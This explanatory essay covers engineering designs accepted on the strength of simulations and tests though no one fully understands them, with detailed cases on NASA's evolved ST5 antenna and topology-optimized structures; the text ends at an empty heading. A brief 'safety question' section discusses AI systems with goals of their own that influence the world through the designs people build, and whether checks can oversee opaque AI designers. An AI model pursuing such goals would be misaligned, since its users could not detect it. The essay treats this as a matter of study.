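# Engineering designs validated by simulation and testing rather than understanding

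## How a design can be accepted without being understood

An engineering design, such as a set of drawings, a circuit layout or a computer model of a part, describes an object in enough detail for someone to build it. Engineers normally support a design with a design rationale, a calculation and a test. The rationale explains why the design has its features, in a form that another engineer could check. A full rationale also records the alternatives the designers rejected and the trade-offs they made. The calculation predicts how the object will behave, and the test compares that prediction with how a real specimen behaves.

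In several fields, engineers now use computers to search for designs and accept the results because they pass simulations, tests or formal checks. Some of these designs are opaque, meaning that they meet their acceptance criteria (the written conditions for building or using them) but nobody can fully explain why they are designed that way.

The rationale for a rib along the underside of a steel bracket might be that it stops the bracket from buckling under a sideways load. A calculation shows how large a load the bracket can bear, and tests at a few loads confirm the calculation. An engineer who has only the test results knows that the bracket held at those loads, but not whether the rib matters, what would happen if the rib were a millimetre thinner, or which untried load would break the bracket. *SEH 5.0 Product Realization*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, notes that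 tests yield data at discrete points. Engineers rely on the rationale and the calculation to predict what happens between those points.

*Academia x Industry* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by chip designers at Meta and university researchers, describes how a reviewer normally traces a circuit's rationale, compares it with known types, and draws on years of seeing similar ones. These habits stop working when an AI system produces a correct circuit that follows no recognizable pattern. The paper also reports that students and designers sometimes cannot explain why an AI-generated solution works, though it gives no count of how often. An AI system rewarded only for correct function, or for low power and small area, is not rewarded for keeping to patterns that people can read. The paper also treats this freedom as a possible advantage, since it may lead the system to circuits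 no engineer would have conceived.

### From specification to use

Acceptance starts with a specification. NASA writes requirements as "shall" statements, and each one needs its own acceptance criteria before checking begins. A separate document, the concept of operations, describes how people will use the product and in what surroundings. The two documents correspond to two checks. Verification is checking that a design meets its specification, and validation is checking that the specification fits the real need. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with the usual shorthand: verification is about building the product right, and validation is about building the right product.

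Suppose a specification requires an electric kettle to switch off when the water reaches 100 °C. Engineers at sea level build one and verify that it switches off at 100 °C every time. A customer then uses it in La Paz, some 3,600 metres up, where water boils at about 88 °C. The water never reaches 100 °C, so the kettle boils dry. The kettle still meets its specification, but the specification was wrong for La Paz. A trial under the conditions of real use would have exposed the mistake. A written rationale would also have exposed it, because anyone who read that the designers chose 100 °C as the boiling point of water could see, without testing a kettle, that the reason fails at altitude.

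Specifications are rarely complete. Lee and colleagues point out that much of what chip companies require is unwritten and known only by their engineers, such as the reasons for exceptions to timing rules or which trade-offs are tolerable. Human designers who share that knowledge follow it without being told, but an AI system that lacks it may break unwritten assumptions. The search determines whatever the criteria neither require nor forbid.

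The design generator is whatever produces the candidate designs. Many generators run a search loop that repeatedly scores a candidate with an objective function and then alters it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes one such loop, which the physicist Mario Krenn's team built to design quantum optics experiments. The team represented an experiment as a graph, whose points and connecting lines stood for beam splitters, photon paths and the like. They began with a very general graph that covered all possible experiments of a given size. A formula measured the gap between the quantum state the graph would produce and the state they wanted, and the program adjusted the graph's parameters until the gap closed. The people who run such a loop know its objective and method exactly, but the loop doesn't produce a reason for any feature of the result.

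Other generators can produce designs without a new search each time. *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability* (de Campos, Drygala and colleagues, 2026) applies invertible neural networks to airfoils and gas combustors. These networks can run backwards from a desired performance to the design parameters that should deliver it. General-purpose AI models can now design hardware too. *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet that the company's model Claude designed. The prototypes worked without any circuitry fixes, whereas the models of little more than a year earlier could not reliably lay out a circuit board.

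A simulator then predicts how each candidate would behave. NASA classes simulation as a form of analysis, which engineers generally use when they have no finished product to test. In automated design, the simulator's scores often guide the search and later count as evidence for the result, so the simulator itself needs to be validated against measurements of real objects. A simulator that assumed sea-level air pressure would have shown the kettle working in La Paz. Validation is even more necessary when the physical simulation is replaced by a surrogate model, a trained network that quickly predicts what the slower simulation would show. De Campos and colleagues use surrogate models and add uncertainty estimates to catch requests that no physical object could satisfy, but they still require validation with classical tools at the end.

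Chip designers are better off at this stage because they have checks that give a definite pass or fail. Lee and colleagues list timing analysis, rules on what a factory can manufacture, and equivalence checking, which is an automatic proof that two circuits give the same outputs for every possible input. Engineers can run these checks without knowing why a circuit looks as it does, but the checks cover only properties that somebody has specified formally.

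The next step is physical testing, which NASA divides into qualification and acceptance tests. Qualification tests push the design to the extremes of its intended environment to show that it works there with the expected margin. Engineers run them once, however many copies they build. Acceptance tests are a smaller set run on every copy to show that the workmanship conforms to the qualified design. Even a thousand passed acceptance tests therefore add little to what anyone knows about the design. If a test gives an unexpected result, the engineers should stop and find out whether the product or the test procedure is at fault, which is harder when nobody can tell what a given part is for.

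Tests can also confirm a design that looked wrong. Krenn's student Soren Arlt used the graph program to look for a way of entangling two particles that had never interacted, and the design it found looked nothing like the known experiment. Krenn was convinced it was a mistake. His team then verified the design with a separate mathematical analysis. Quanta Magazine reports that in December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built the experiment and found that it worked.

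Release is the decision to let people use the object. NASA bases it on certification, an audit in which an authority examines the evidence from verification "and other activities". That wording allows a rationale but does not require one. Practice in regulated industries may be stricter. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025) reports interviews with ten practitioners about AI tools that draft design documents. Nine complained that the outputs lacked transparency, and one participant kept such drafts from outside parties because "we can't explain them properly". Ten interviews are thin evidence, and a drafted document differs from an optimized part, but the interviews suggest that some outside reviewers expect reasons along with results.

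Builders of automated systems tend to leave the decision to accept a design with people. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) describes an AI system that works in a loop with conventional physics solvers and produces designs that rival human-optimized ones and beat them on some key measures. Accountable human engineers remain in charge of type approval, the step at which an authority approves a design for use. The paper argues that the chain of accountability must be clear if an approved design later fails in service.

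Monitoring in use is the last stage. NASA expects its systems engineers to stay involved during operations and to help change the design when the mission changes or unintended consequences appear. In the handbook, NASA also cautions against treating a product's good record in one system as proof that it will work in another, and calls for new qualification tests when the environment is harsher. Knowing the rationale for a design lets an engineer judge which changes in its surroundings are likely to matter; without it, she has to guess or treat every change as possibly important. Problems found late are expensive to fix in hardware in any case, because engineers can't patch a finished chip as they would a program.

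### Unknown physics, unexplained shapes and opaque designers

People who say that nobody understands a design may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

People who say a design is not understood may mean that nobody knows the physics. A formula can fit the data even though no theory explains it. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and his collaborators used machine learning to find a formula that predicts the density of clumps of dark matter, and it fits better than one made by people. Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that "it's lacking the story about how you get there". An engineer who relied on such a formula could trust it only near the data it was fitted to, because she would have no theory to show where the fit stops holding.

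More often, engineers know the physics but can't explain why a design has the shape it does. Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology wanted a better design for LIGO, the pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves by comparing laser beams in four-kilometre arms. His team gave Krenn's software a stock of lenses, mirrors and lasers to combine. No one could read the first designs, and even after the researchers cleaned up the output, the design baffled them. It took them months to work out that an extra three-kilometre ring, in which light circulates before it reaches the detector, probably reduces quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier. According to Adhikari, the idea would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and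 Adhikari, 2023) presents more than 50 designs that outperform planned next-generation detectors in simulation under realistic constraints.

The physicists had the equations for the ring, and the software could calculate its effect, but they could not foresee that effect themselves. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) draw on a definition by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, under which scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognize without exact calculation. By that standard, a simulator can predict a design's behavior perfectly and leave its users with no understanding of it. Understanding may come later, though Krenn and Champion say it usually takes weeks per design. They also report that representing designs as graphs and heavily pruning needless parts now often yields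 solutions people can grasp at once. People may not spend weeks studying an ordinary commercial part, since it will pass its tests whether or not they understand it.

Most well-known opaque designs, such as the bent-wire antenna that an evolutionary algorithm produced for a NASA spacecraft, have unexplained shapes but familiar physics. An engineer can read that algorithm's rules for varying and selecting candidates. Using a trained neural network as the designer adds a different difficulty, because nobody can read how it works. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training of a network, which follows a clear procedure for reducing errors, from the trained network, whose rules for turning inputs into outputs people generally cannot make out. Every number inside the trained network can be inspected, but Duede (2022) explains in *Deep Learning Opacity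 in Scientific Discovery* that these numbers have no general translation into terms that show a person how the parts produce the result.

A design can be understandable even if the process that produced it is not. A language model may produce a conventional circuit that any electrical engineer can follow, although nobody can trace how the model arrived at it. In other cases, both the process and the design seem to be opaque, as with the wireless chips that a team led by Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton designed using deep learning. Futurism quoted Sengupta as saying of the layouts, "Humans cannot really understand them."

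Philosophers disagree about how much an opaque designer matters. Duede argues that it need not matter, provided that people justify the output by separate means. He uses the old distinction between the context of discovery, where ideas may come from anywhere, and the context of justification, where they must be tested. In one of his cases, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The mathematicians then identified the three geometric quantities that the predictions depended on most and used them to frame a conjecture. A proof of such a conjecture does not rely on the network, so the network's opacity cannot weaken it.

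*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) replies that discovery and justification are often intertwined, because researchers decide which outputs to pursue and how to check them based on their expectations and judgments of reliability. This reply is stronger in engineering than in mathematics, because a proof about knots covers every knot in its scope, whereas a test programme covers only the conditions somebody chose to try. Duede's argument applies to a machine-made design only to the extent that the separate check is strong. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) accepts that people can come to trust a method without understanding how it works, but notes that trust is easier to establish in a transparent model, because its users can work out when it will be reliable.

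### The safety question

An AI system that only hands over designs still affects the world, though it may look safer than one that acts for itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that even an AI that only answers questions influences the world through the decisions of its users, and that this influence would be a cause for concern if the system had goals of its own. People disagree about how much safety comes from confining an AI to advice. Designs affect the world especially directly, because people build the object, install it and may depend on it for years.

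The acceptance step comes between the AI system and the finished object, so safety depends heavily on it. For opaque designs, this step consists mainly of simulations, tests and formal checks, most of which engineers developed for products whose designers could explain them. The safety question is how much assurance these checks can give when no human can explain the design and nobody can read the workings of the AI system that produced it.

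## NASA's evolved spacecraft antenna

The bent-wire antenna mentioned earlier flew on Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission that launched three 25-kilogram satellites on 22 March 2006 to measure the Earth's magnetic field and test new components. The Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University held the antenna contract and produced a design using human expertise and ordinary antenna software. Working independently, a group under the computer scientist Jason Lohn at NASA's Ames Research Center also designed one, using an evolutionary algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) describes the result as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Lohn's group published its requirements, scoring formula and test results, which show fairly exactly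 how much of the design people understood.

### What the antenna had to do

NASA first planned an orbit that would take the satellites about 35,000 km from Earth, where they would communicate with a 34-metre dish on the ground. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the resulting antenna requirements.

The main requirement concerned gain, which measures how strongly an antenna radiates in a given direction. Engineers express gain in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 3 decibels is about a doubling of power and 10 decibels a tenfold increase. The unit for ST5 was the dBic, which compares the antenna with an imaginary one that radiates circularly polarized waves equally in all directions. The electric field in such waves turns like a corkscrew, so the signal does not fade in and out as a satellite spins.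 An antenna with a gain of 0 dBic in some direction radiates as strongly that way as the imaginary one. ST5 needed at least 0 dBic at every angle from 40 to 80 degrees away from the zenith, all the way around that axis. The zenith here means the direction pointing straight out from the deck that carries the antenna.

Another requirement limited how much power the antenna could reflect. If an antenna is badly matched to the line that feeds it, some of the power bounces back and sets up a standing wave. The voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR) is the highest voltage along the line divided by the lowest, and a ratio of 1 means nothing bounces back. ST5 allowed a VSWR of up to 1.2 at the transmitting frequency, 8470 MHz (million cycles per second), and up to 1.5 at the receiving frequency, 7209.125 MHz. At these limits, the antenna would reflect slightly under 1% of the power when transmitting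 and 4% when receiving. The waves at these frequencies are roughly 3.5 and 4.2 cm long.

The antenna also had to weigh less than 165 g and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm (six inches) in height and diameter. Lohn and colleagues attributed most of the difficulty to combining a wide beam of circularly polarized waves with a wide range of frequencies.

### How the search worked

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, each encoded as a set of values called its chromosome. It scores every candidate with an objective function, called the fitness function, and uses the better candidates as parents of the next population. Mutation makes small random changes to a parent's values, and crossover combines parts of two parents. The first population is usually poor. In an account published by NASA, Greg Hornby of the Ames group compared the process to breeding horses or dogs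 and said that the population eventually converges and stops improving.

Before the search began, the Ames group drew on experience with wire antennas to narrow it to designs with four identical arms, each a quarter turn from the next. The algorithm had to design only one arm, which the software then copied three times. The group encoded the arm as a small program in a language modelled on LOGO, a teaching language in which commands steer a drawing "turtle". One command moved forward by a given length and left a wire of a given thickness behind. Three others turned the direction of travel about the three axes of space. Every program started from the same upright feed wire, 0.4 cm long. Wherever the program branched, the wire branched too.

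The population held 200 such programs. For each one, a simulator called NEC4 (the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, version 4) calculated the VSWR and the gain, and the fitness function turned these into a single number, with lower numbers better:

F = V × G × O

V, the penalty for reflection, is the product of two adjusted VSWR values, one for each frequency. If the VSWR exceeds 1.25 at the receiving frequency or 1.15 at the transmitting frequency, the formula adds twice the excess to that value. It treats any value below 1.1 as 1.1, because lowering it further doesn't help the mission.

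G is the penalty for weak gain. The software sampled the gain in about 800 directions, spaced 5 degrees apart, from 40 to 90 degrees off the zenith and all the way around. G is 1 plus a tenth of the sum of the shortfalls below 0.5 dBic. O, the outlier penalty, is 1 plus a tenth of the number of directions in which the gain was below 0.01 dBic.

Suppose a candidate has a VSWR of 1.2 on receiving and 1.25 on transmitting, and a gain of −0.5 dBic in ten directions. The adjustment raises the transmitting value to 1.45, so V is 1.2 × 1.45, or 1.74. Ten shortfalls of 1 decibel make G equal 2, and ten failed directions make O equal 2. The score is 6.96. If a mutation raises the gain in those ten directions above 0.5 dBic and changes nothing else, the score drops to 1.74. The best possible score is 1.21.

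The group also ran a simpler algorithm, with a population of 50, that did not allow branches. It represented each arm by the coordinates of its corners, twelve numbers for an arm of four segments. Its fitness function scored only the gain pattern, not reflection. The group built the best antenna from each algorithm, and the two still performed very similarly.

According to SpaceRef's *'Borg' Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna*, 80 personal computers took about ten hours to produce the initial design, and Lohn said the software examined millions of candidates. In NASA's account, Bruce Blevins of the Physical Science Laboratory estimated that an experienced designer would need 12 years of full-time work to go through 100,000 designs, with no guarantee of finding one as good.

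The winning antenna, ST5-3-10, came from the branching algorithm and looked like a ball of unwound paper clips. "No human would build an antenna as crazy as this," Lohn said. Its program is also hard to read. Two turns are enough to set the angle between one wire and the next, but the program contains runs of up to a dozen. The fitness function did not reward a simple program or an understandable shape, so the search did not favor either. Lohn and colleagues give no reason for any individual bend in the wire.

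The engineers could still explain a good deal about the antenna. The equations in NEC4 are standard physics, people had chosen the four-armed layout, and anyone could recompute a candidate's score by hand from the simulated gains. But the engineers had no reason to prefer this set of bends to a slightly different one, other than that it scored better.

### Allowing for errors in the simulator

A search guided by a simulator can produce designs that work only in simulation, and the Ames group took several precautions against this. First, it set the fitness function's gain target at 0.5 dBic, about 12% more power than the mission's required 0 dBic, so that a small error in the simulated gain would not push a real antenna below the requirement. It also set VSWR thresholds of 1.15 and 1.25, which were stricter than the mission's limits.

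The software also accounted for manufacturing errors, since nobody can bend and solder a wire exactly as the computer specifies. It evaluated every candidate several times, each time with small random changes to the joint angles and the wire thickness, and kept the worst score. A shape that worked only if built perfectly would therefore score badly and die out. Lohn and colleagues noticed that antennas evolved with this manufacturing noise also tended to perform well over a broader range of frequencies.

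The metal deck beneath the antenna reflects radio waves and has edges, but the satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, and simulating all of it for every candidate would have taken too long. During the search, the group therefore treated the deck as an infinite flat metal sheet. They then simulated the best designs again on a finite sheet with the size and shape of the satellite's top. NASA's popular account gives a slightly different impression, since it says that the software designed the antenna as if it were bolted onto the spacecraft, whereas the group used the more realistic sheet only to check the finalists.

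The group later designed an antenna for TDRS-C, a NASA communications satellite. In a paper written after the ST5 launch, Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that only one design from a long three-stage search exceeded the specifications in the NEC4 simulator. They analysed that design with a second, more accurate simulator, tuned it slightly, and built it. Measurements largely agreed with the simulation. A second simulator is a useful check because it is unlikely to share any errors that the search exploited in the first.

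The decisive test of ST5-3-10 came when NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center measured a prototype in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves so that echoes do not distort the readings. Lohn and colleagues concluded that the antenna was "100% compliant" with the mission's performance requirements, but its measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that proper matching would bring the VSWR within specification. The explanation is plausible, since VSWR depends on the connection as much as on the antenna, and they had simulations to support it. But on this requirement, the claim of compliance rested on a prediction by the antenna's own designers.

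Chamber tests are stronger evidence for an antenna than for most products. A passive piece of wire has no software, memory or moving parts, so the engineers had little to vary besides direction and frequency. Physics also limits how abruptly the gain of such a small antenna can change with direction, although reflections from the satellite can add finer ripples. The engineers could therefore infer much about the gain between measured directions from general knowledge of antennas, without a rationale for this particular design.

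### Comparison with the contractor's antenna

Besides the mission requirements, NASA issued a "desired" specification that called for more gain at low angles, rising to 4 dBic at 90 degrees from the zenith. The mission managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to this specification, and the contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory, designed one accordingly. Its antenna was a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound in a spiral. The Ames group's fitness function left out the desired values. In an entry for a 2004 award, Lohn, Hornby and Linden pointed out that the contractor's antenna did not meet the mission requirements and that theirs did. This is correct, but it makes the contest sound more one-sided than it was.

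The two antennas were thus designed to somewhat different criteria. The contractor's engineers could consider what the managers would accept, while the algorithm worked only from the formula. If the managers had cared more about the desired pattern, a fully compliant evolved antenna might have been the less useful of the two. The group's 2008 paper, *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden), calls the evolved antennas comparable in performance to the contractor's, but Hornby and colleagues wrote three years later that both evolved antennas had outperformed it.

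The evolved antenna was simpler to assemble because it needed neither a phasing circuit nor a matching network, the extra components that adapt an antenna to its feed line, but its branching arms were hard to make without automated machinery. Lohn and colleagues estimated that designing it and building the first prototype took three person-months, compared with five for the helix. The estimate seems to leave out the software, which took four computer scientists two years to develop, according to SpaceRef. That development time matters less with each new antenna the software designs, and the group soon had to design another.

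### The orbit change

NASA had planned to launch ST5 in spare space on a rocket carrying a larger satellite. According to Carlisle, Webb and Slavin (2004), in *Space Technology 5*, the project spent four years without finding a place on one and was then told to plan for its own small rocket, the Pegasus XL. This rocket could not reach the original orbit, which was roughly equatorial and stretched from about 300 to 36,000 km above the Earth. The new orbit passed over the poles and rose no higher than about 4,500 km, so a satellite would complete it in 136 minutes instead of almost eleven hours.

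News of the new orbit came while the first evolved antenna, ST5-3-10, was undergoing qualification tests for flight. The satellites would now also have to communicate at angles close to the zenith, which the old requirements did not cover. NASA added a requirement of at least −5 dBic from 0 to 40 degrees from the zenith, or about a third of the power of the imaginary reference antenna. ST5-3-10 could not meet even this lenient requirement, because a four-armed antenna of this kind radiates nothing toward the zenith.

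Linden and colleagues attribute the null to symmetry. All four arms draw on the same feed, so at any moment the current in one arm mirrors the current in the opposite arm. Wherever current flows sideways in one arm, an equal current flows the other way at the same height in the opposite arm. Directly above the antenna, the waves from these two currents cancel. Vertical currents radiate nothing in that direction, because a current does not radiate along its own line. The cancellation is complete for any arm shape, as long as all four arms are identical.

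The engineers could therefore explain the antenna's most important limitation without explaining any of its bends. Their explanation, based on symmetry, covered every antenna the existing search could have produced, so they knew at once that running the search longer would not help. Without this explanation, they might have added the new requirement to the fitness function, run the search again on four-armed antennas, and spent weeks wondering whether the algorithm needed more time.

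Chamber tests had already shown the problem. Lohn and colleagues noted in 2003 that the minimum gain fell steeply within 20 degrees of the zenith, but they accepted this because the requirements began at 40 degrees. In a second paper from 2004, Carlisle and colleagues report that the contractor's conventional helix, which its designers had optimized for the old orbit, also had a sharp dip in gain at the zenith. The helix would still work with NASA's largest dishes, but not acceptably with the 10-metre dish at McMurdo in Antarctica, the station with the best view of the new orbit.

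For the redesign, the Ames group gave up symmetry and searched for an antenna with a single arm. They also ruled out branches, because they had found branching antennas hard to build precisely enough. The random errors in the simulation had favoured shapes that tolerated small inaccuracies, but this had not made the shapes easy to build, which the group learned only by trying to make one.

The team kept the reflection penalty and replaced the other two terms. The new gain penalty could set a different target and weight for each angle. From the zenith down to 80 degrees, the target was 2 dBic, with a heavier penalty below 0 dBic. At 60 degrees, a gain of 1 dBic added 1 point to the penalty before weighting, whereas a gain of −1 dBic added 5. Angles near the zenith had much smaller weights than those between 40 and 80 degrees because the requirement there was more lenient. The last term penalized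 unevenness around the axis, since the satellite would spin and an uneven pattern would make the signal rise and fall with each turn.

Within a month of the orbit change, the group had evolved and built new antennas. The NASA brief *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* mentions two new prototypes, one of which NASA approved for the mission. Tests in the Goddard chamber confirmed that this antenna, ST5-33-142-7, met the revised requirements. People had diagnosed the problem and devised the new class of shapes and the new formula that the algorithm used to determine the bends.

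### In orbit

The redesign also gave the evolved antenna a larger role. NASA classed it as a demonstration technology, meaning the satellites did not depend on it. The original plan was to fly it on one or two satellites as a backup, with a tenth to a hundredth of the main antenna's signal power. After the orbit change, both antennas on a satellite would have equally good views of the ground stations. The evolved antennas could still be redesigned quickly because nobody had yet built the flight copies. The project team decided to fly one on each satellite and divide the signal equally between it and a helix on the opposite deck.

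Tests on a mock-up of the satellite supported this decision. Linden and colleagues report an efficiency of 38% with two helices, 80% with one antenna of each type, which is how the satellites flew, and 93% with two evolved antennas. Efficiency ordinarily means the share of the power fed to an antenna that it emits as radio waves. Carlisle and colleagues attribute the evolved antenna's high efficiency to its lack of a matching network, so this advantage, like the null, had an ordinary engineering explanation.

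*Space Technology 5*, a report by Carlisle and Webb written after the mission, describes full qualification and acceptance testing of every component. The assembled satellites then underwent tests for vibration, shock, vacuum and extreme temperatures. The evolved antenna went through the same tests as any other part, and none of them required anyone to explain its shape.

Controllers used the evolved antennas extensively while the satellites were in orbit, and Carlisle and Webb judge that the antennas "performed very well". The satellites completed their planned 90 days, and NASA finished shutting them down on 30 June 2006. The flight record therefore covers three copies of one antenna, each working alongside a conventional antenna, over about three months.

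## Structures shaped by topology optimization

The search that produced the ST5 antenna altered wires at random and kept the designs that scored better. For parts that carry loads, engineers more often use topology optimization, in which a program places material in some parts of a given space and leaves other parts empty. The program calculates how each small change would affect the score, so it doesn't have to try changes at random. The resulting brackets and beams often look like bones. Engineers can explain much more about these shapes than about the bends in the antenna, though not everything.

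### The density method

*A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization* (Ferrari and Sigmund, 2020) gives a complete program for the standard density method. An engineer specifies the space the part may fill, its supports and loads, and how much material it may use. She can also mark regions that must stay solid, such as the metal around a bolt hole, or that must stay empty. The program divides the space into small cells, 30,000 of them in the paper's main example, and gives each cell a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It starts with the material spread evenly.

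The objective function is compliance, the load multiplied by the distance the loaded point moves. This is twice the work that a slowly applied load does on the part. A stiffer part has lower compliance, and the program looks for the lowest compliance it can find using the allotted material.

To calculate compliance, the program needs a stiffness for partly filled cells. It uses the rule

E = Emin + ρ^p (E0 − Emin)

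E0 is the stiffness of the solid material, and Emin is a tiny stiffness given to empty cells to keep the equations solvable. The exponent p is usually 3, so a half-dense cell has about one eighth of the stiffness of a solid one (0.5³ = 0.125). If two neighbouring half-dense cells share a load side by side, together they provide about a quarter of a solid cell's stiffness. Moving all their material into one cell gives the full stiffness of a solid cell. Because intermediate densities provide little stiffness for the material they use, the rule pushes cells toward solid or empty, which a factory can make.

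The program then repeats a loop. It smooths the densities with a filter, which replaces each one with a weighted average of those nearby, and calculates how far every point moves under the loads. From these movements it works out the gradient, which shows how much the compliance c would change if a cell became slightly denser. Leaving the filter aside, the gradient for each cell is

∂c/∂ρ = −p ρ^(p−1) (E0 − Emin) s

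where s measures how strongly the loads deform the cell. The program adds material where it would reduce compliance most and takes it from where it does least, keeping the total within the limit. It changes each density only a little per round, because the gradient is accurate only for small changes.

Papadopoulos, Farrell and Surowiec (2020) explain in *Computing multiple solutions of topology optimization problems* that without a filter or similar restriction, programs often produce checkerboards of solid and empty cells, and a finer grid gives ever thinner struts. The thickness of the thinnest struts therefore depends partly on the filter radius someone chose.

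### Why this branch and not another

When the loop settles, an extra gram of material would be equally useful in every cell of intermediate density, more useful in the solid cells and less useful in the empty ones. Every strut therefore adds enough stiffness under the listed loads to justify its material. An engineer can trace the forces from the loads to the supports, or delete a strut in the simulator and see how much stiffness the part loses. Ryan McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who has designed many such parts, told NASA that they look "somewhat alien and weird" but make sense "once you see them in function".

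The engineer can't say why the part has this arrangement of struts rather than another. The loop stops at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, but a very different design may be better. A common precaution is to start with p = 1, which doesn't penalize intermediate densities, and raise it gradually. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a six-bar truss for which this fails. Two densities that add up to 1 determine the whole design. From a poor starting point, the program settles on 0.5 and 0.5 and stays there however high p rises. With their formula at p = 3, this design scores 34.7, while densities of 0 and 1 score 19.6 (lower is better).

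Each run of the loop produces one design, but some programs search for several. *Simplifying deflation for non-convex optimization* (2022) reports 20 rounds of such a search on two standard structural problems, and notes that researchers have rarely studied how to find optima that look different from one another.

Some features also depend on the software's settings. In *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, McClelland advises Goddard engineers to adjust the target mass until the design "looks good", and shows that a finer grid can give a part more struts. The choice of grid may therefore be part of the reason a bracket has five branches instead of four.

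Omitting a load from the list is a bigger danger to safety than this gap in the rationale. A bracket can be stiff enough without being the stiffest possible, and a simulation can confirm its stiffness under every listed load.

### A missing load case

Suppose a part must hold up a weight one metre above the ground, and the engineer specifies only the vertical load. A single vertical bar is then the stiffest use of a given amount of material. If the bar's ends are pinned, so that they turn freely like hinges, it has no stiffness against a sideways push. It will still get the best possible score in the simulation, which includes no sideways load.

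The engineer could instead divide the same material between two bars that meet at the top and lean outward at an angle θ from the vertical. The pair's vertical stiffness is cos⁴θ times that of the single bar, and its sideways stiffness is sin²θ cos²θ times the single bar's vertical stiffness. At 30 degrees, these factors are 56% and 19%. An optimizer given only the vertical load will never produce the pair, because leaning the bars at that angle reduces vertical stiffness by 44% and the added sideways stiffness doesn't count toward the objective. The pair still has no stiffness against a push at right angles to the plane of the two bars, a load case that would require a third bar.

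A human designer would probably add bracing out of habit, even if the specification didn't require it, but the optimizer removes any material that isn't needed to carry the listed loads. If only a single bar remains, a physical test would soon topple it. But a part with dozens of struts may be weak in one direction at one joint, and a test that applies only the listed loads could miss that.

Kočvara (2013), in *On Robustness Criteria and Robust Topology Optimization with Uncertain Loads*, set out to automate a check that industrial engineers make by tilting each load by up to 30 degrees. His program finds the small change in a load that harms the design most. It then calculates the design's vulnerability, which is the compliance under the changed load divided by the compliance under the original one. For a single bar like the one above, this ratio approaches infinity. The program adds the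 harmful load to the list and optimizes again, which reduces the ratio to 2.25. After one more load, the design meets his limit of 1.05. The method varies loads only at points where the engineer has already placed one, so it doesn't account for forces the engineer overlooked elsewhere, such as a technician leaning on the part.

McClelland warns of a similar problem in practice at Goddard. When a structure holds one component more than ten times as heavy as another, the software sometimes leaves the lighter one's mounting points disconnected from the rest of the part, because the load there is too small to justify the material. He recommends modeling the lighter component as heavier than it is, or joining its mounts to the main structure by hand. The guide also calls for a separate load case along each of the three axes, which would have caught the missing sideways push.

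Other methods build uncertainty into the objective function. *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (Dapogny, Prando and Thibert, 2025) compares their drawbacks. Optimizing for the worst load within some bound can produce a part that performs poorly under ordinary loads because it was designed for an unlikely one. Optimizing the average performance over many possible loads requires knowing how likely each load is, which engineers rarely do. The paper proposes starting with a rough estimate of these probabilities and optimizing for the least favourable set of probabilities close to it. It also cites an extreme case in which an infinitesimal change in the load turns the best internal structure into the worst possible one. All these methods protect only against the variations that engineers think to include.

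### Buckling, fatigue and flaws

Compliance is a single number for the whole part, so a part can score very well and still be close to failing in a way that compliance doesn't measure. For example, it may be close to buckling, in which a slender strut under compression bows sideways and collapses. A tube twice as wide as a solid rod, with the same length and cross-sectional area, has the same compliance when compressed but can bear seven times the load before it buckles.

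Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loading. Cracks tend to start where the stress peaks or the surface is rough. A sharp notch hardly changes a part's overall compliance, but it may determine how long the part lasts. Printed metal may also contain hidden flaws, whereas the basic density method treats every solid cell as sound.

Engineers can add constraints to address these failures. Programs such as the one in *An efficient 146-line 3D sensitivity analysis code of stress-based topology optimization* (2021) account for stress as well as stiffness. This takes more calculation, because a stress limit has to hold everywhere in the part. To account for flaws, *Topology optimization with worst-case handling of material uncertainties* (2018) develops a method that assumes the material is weak where weakness would do the most harm. The paper covers local failures and variations from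 printing with metal powder.

Goddard mostly checks for buckling and stress after the optimization. McClelland writes that engineers there have not yet explored buckling constraints much, and that such constraints can lengthen the run and don't work with every manufacturing option. He adds that the designs usually pass a separate buckling check easily. Engineers must also reanalyse the stresses on a finer grid, because the optimizer's coarse grid misses peaks near the bolts. They then apply safety factors, generally 1.25 against permanent bending and 1.4 against breaking.

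The second analysis also requires judgement, because an engineer has to know why a stress peak appears before she can safely disregard it. In one of the guide's examples, the simulator shows a stress of 232.5 megapascals beside a bolt hole. McClelland tells engineers to use the 83 megapascals one cell further away, because the higher figure comes from treating the bolt as infinitely rigid.

### Built parts

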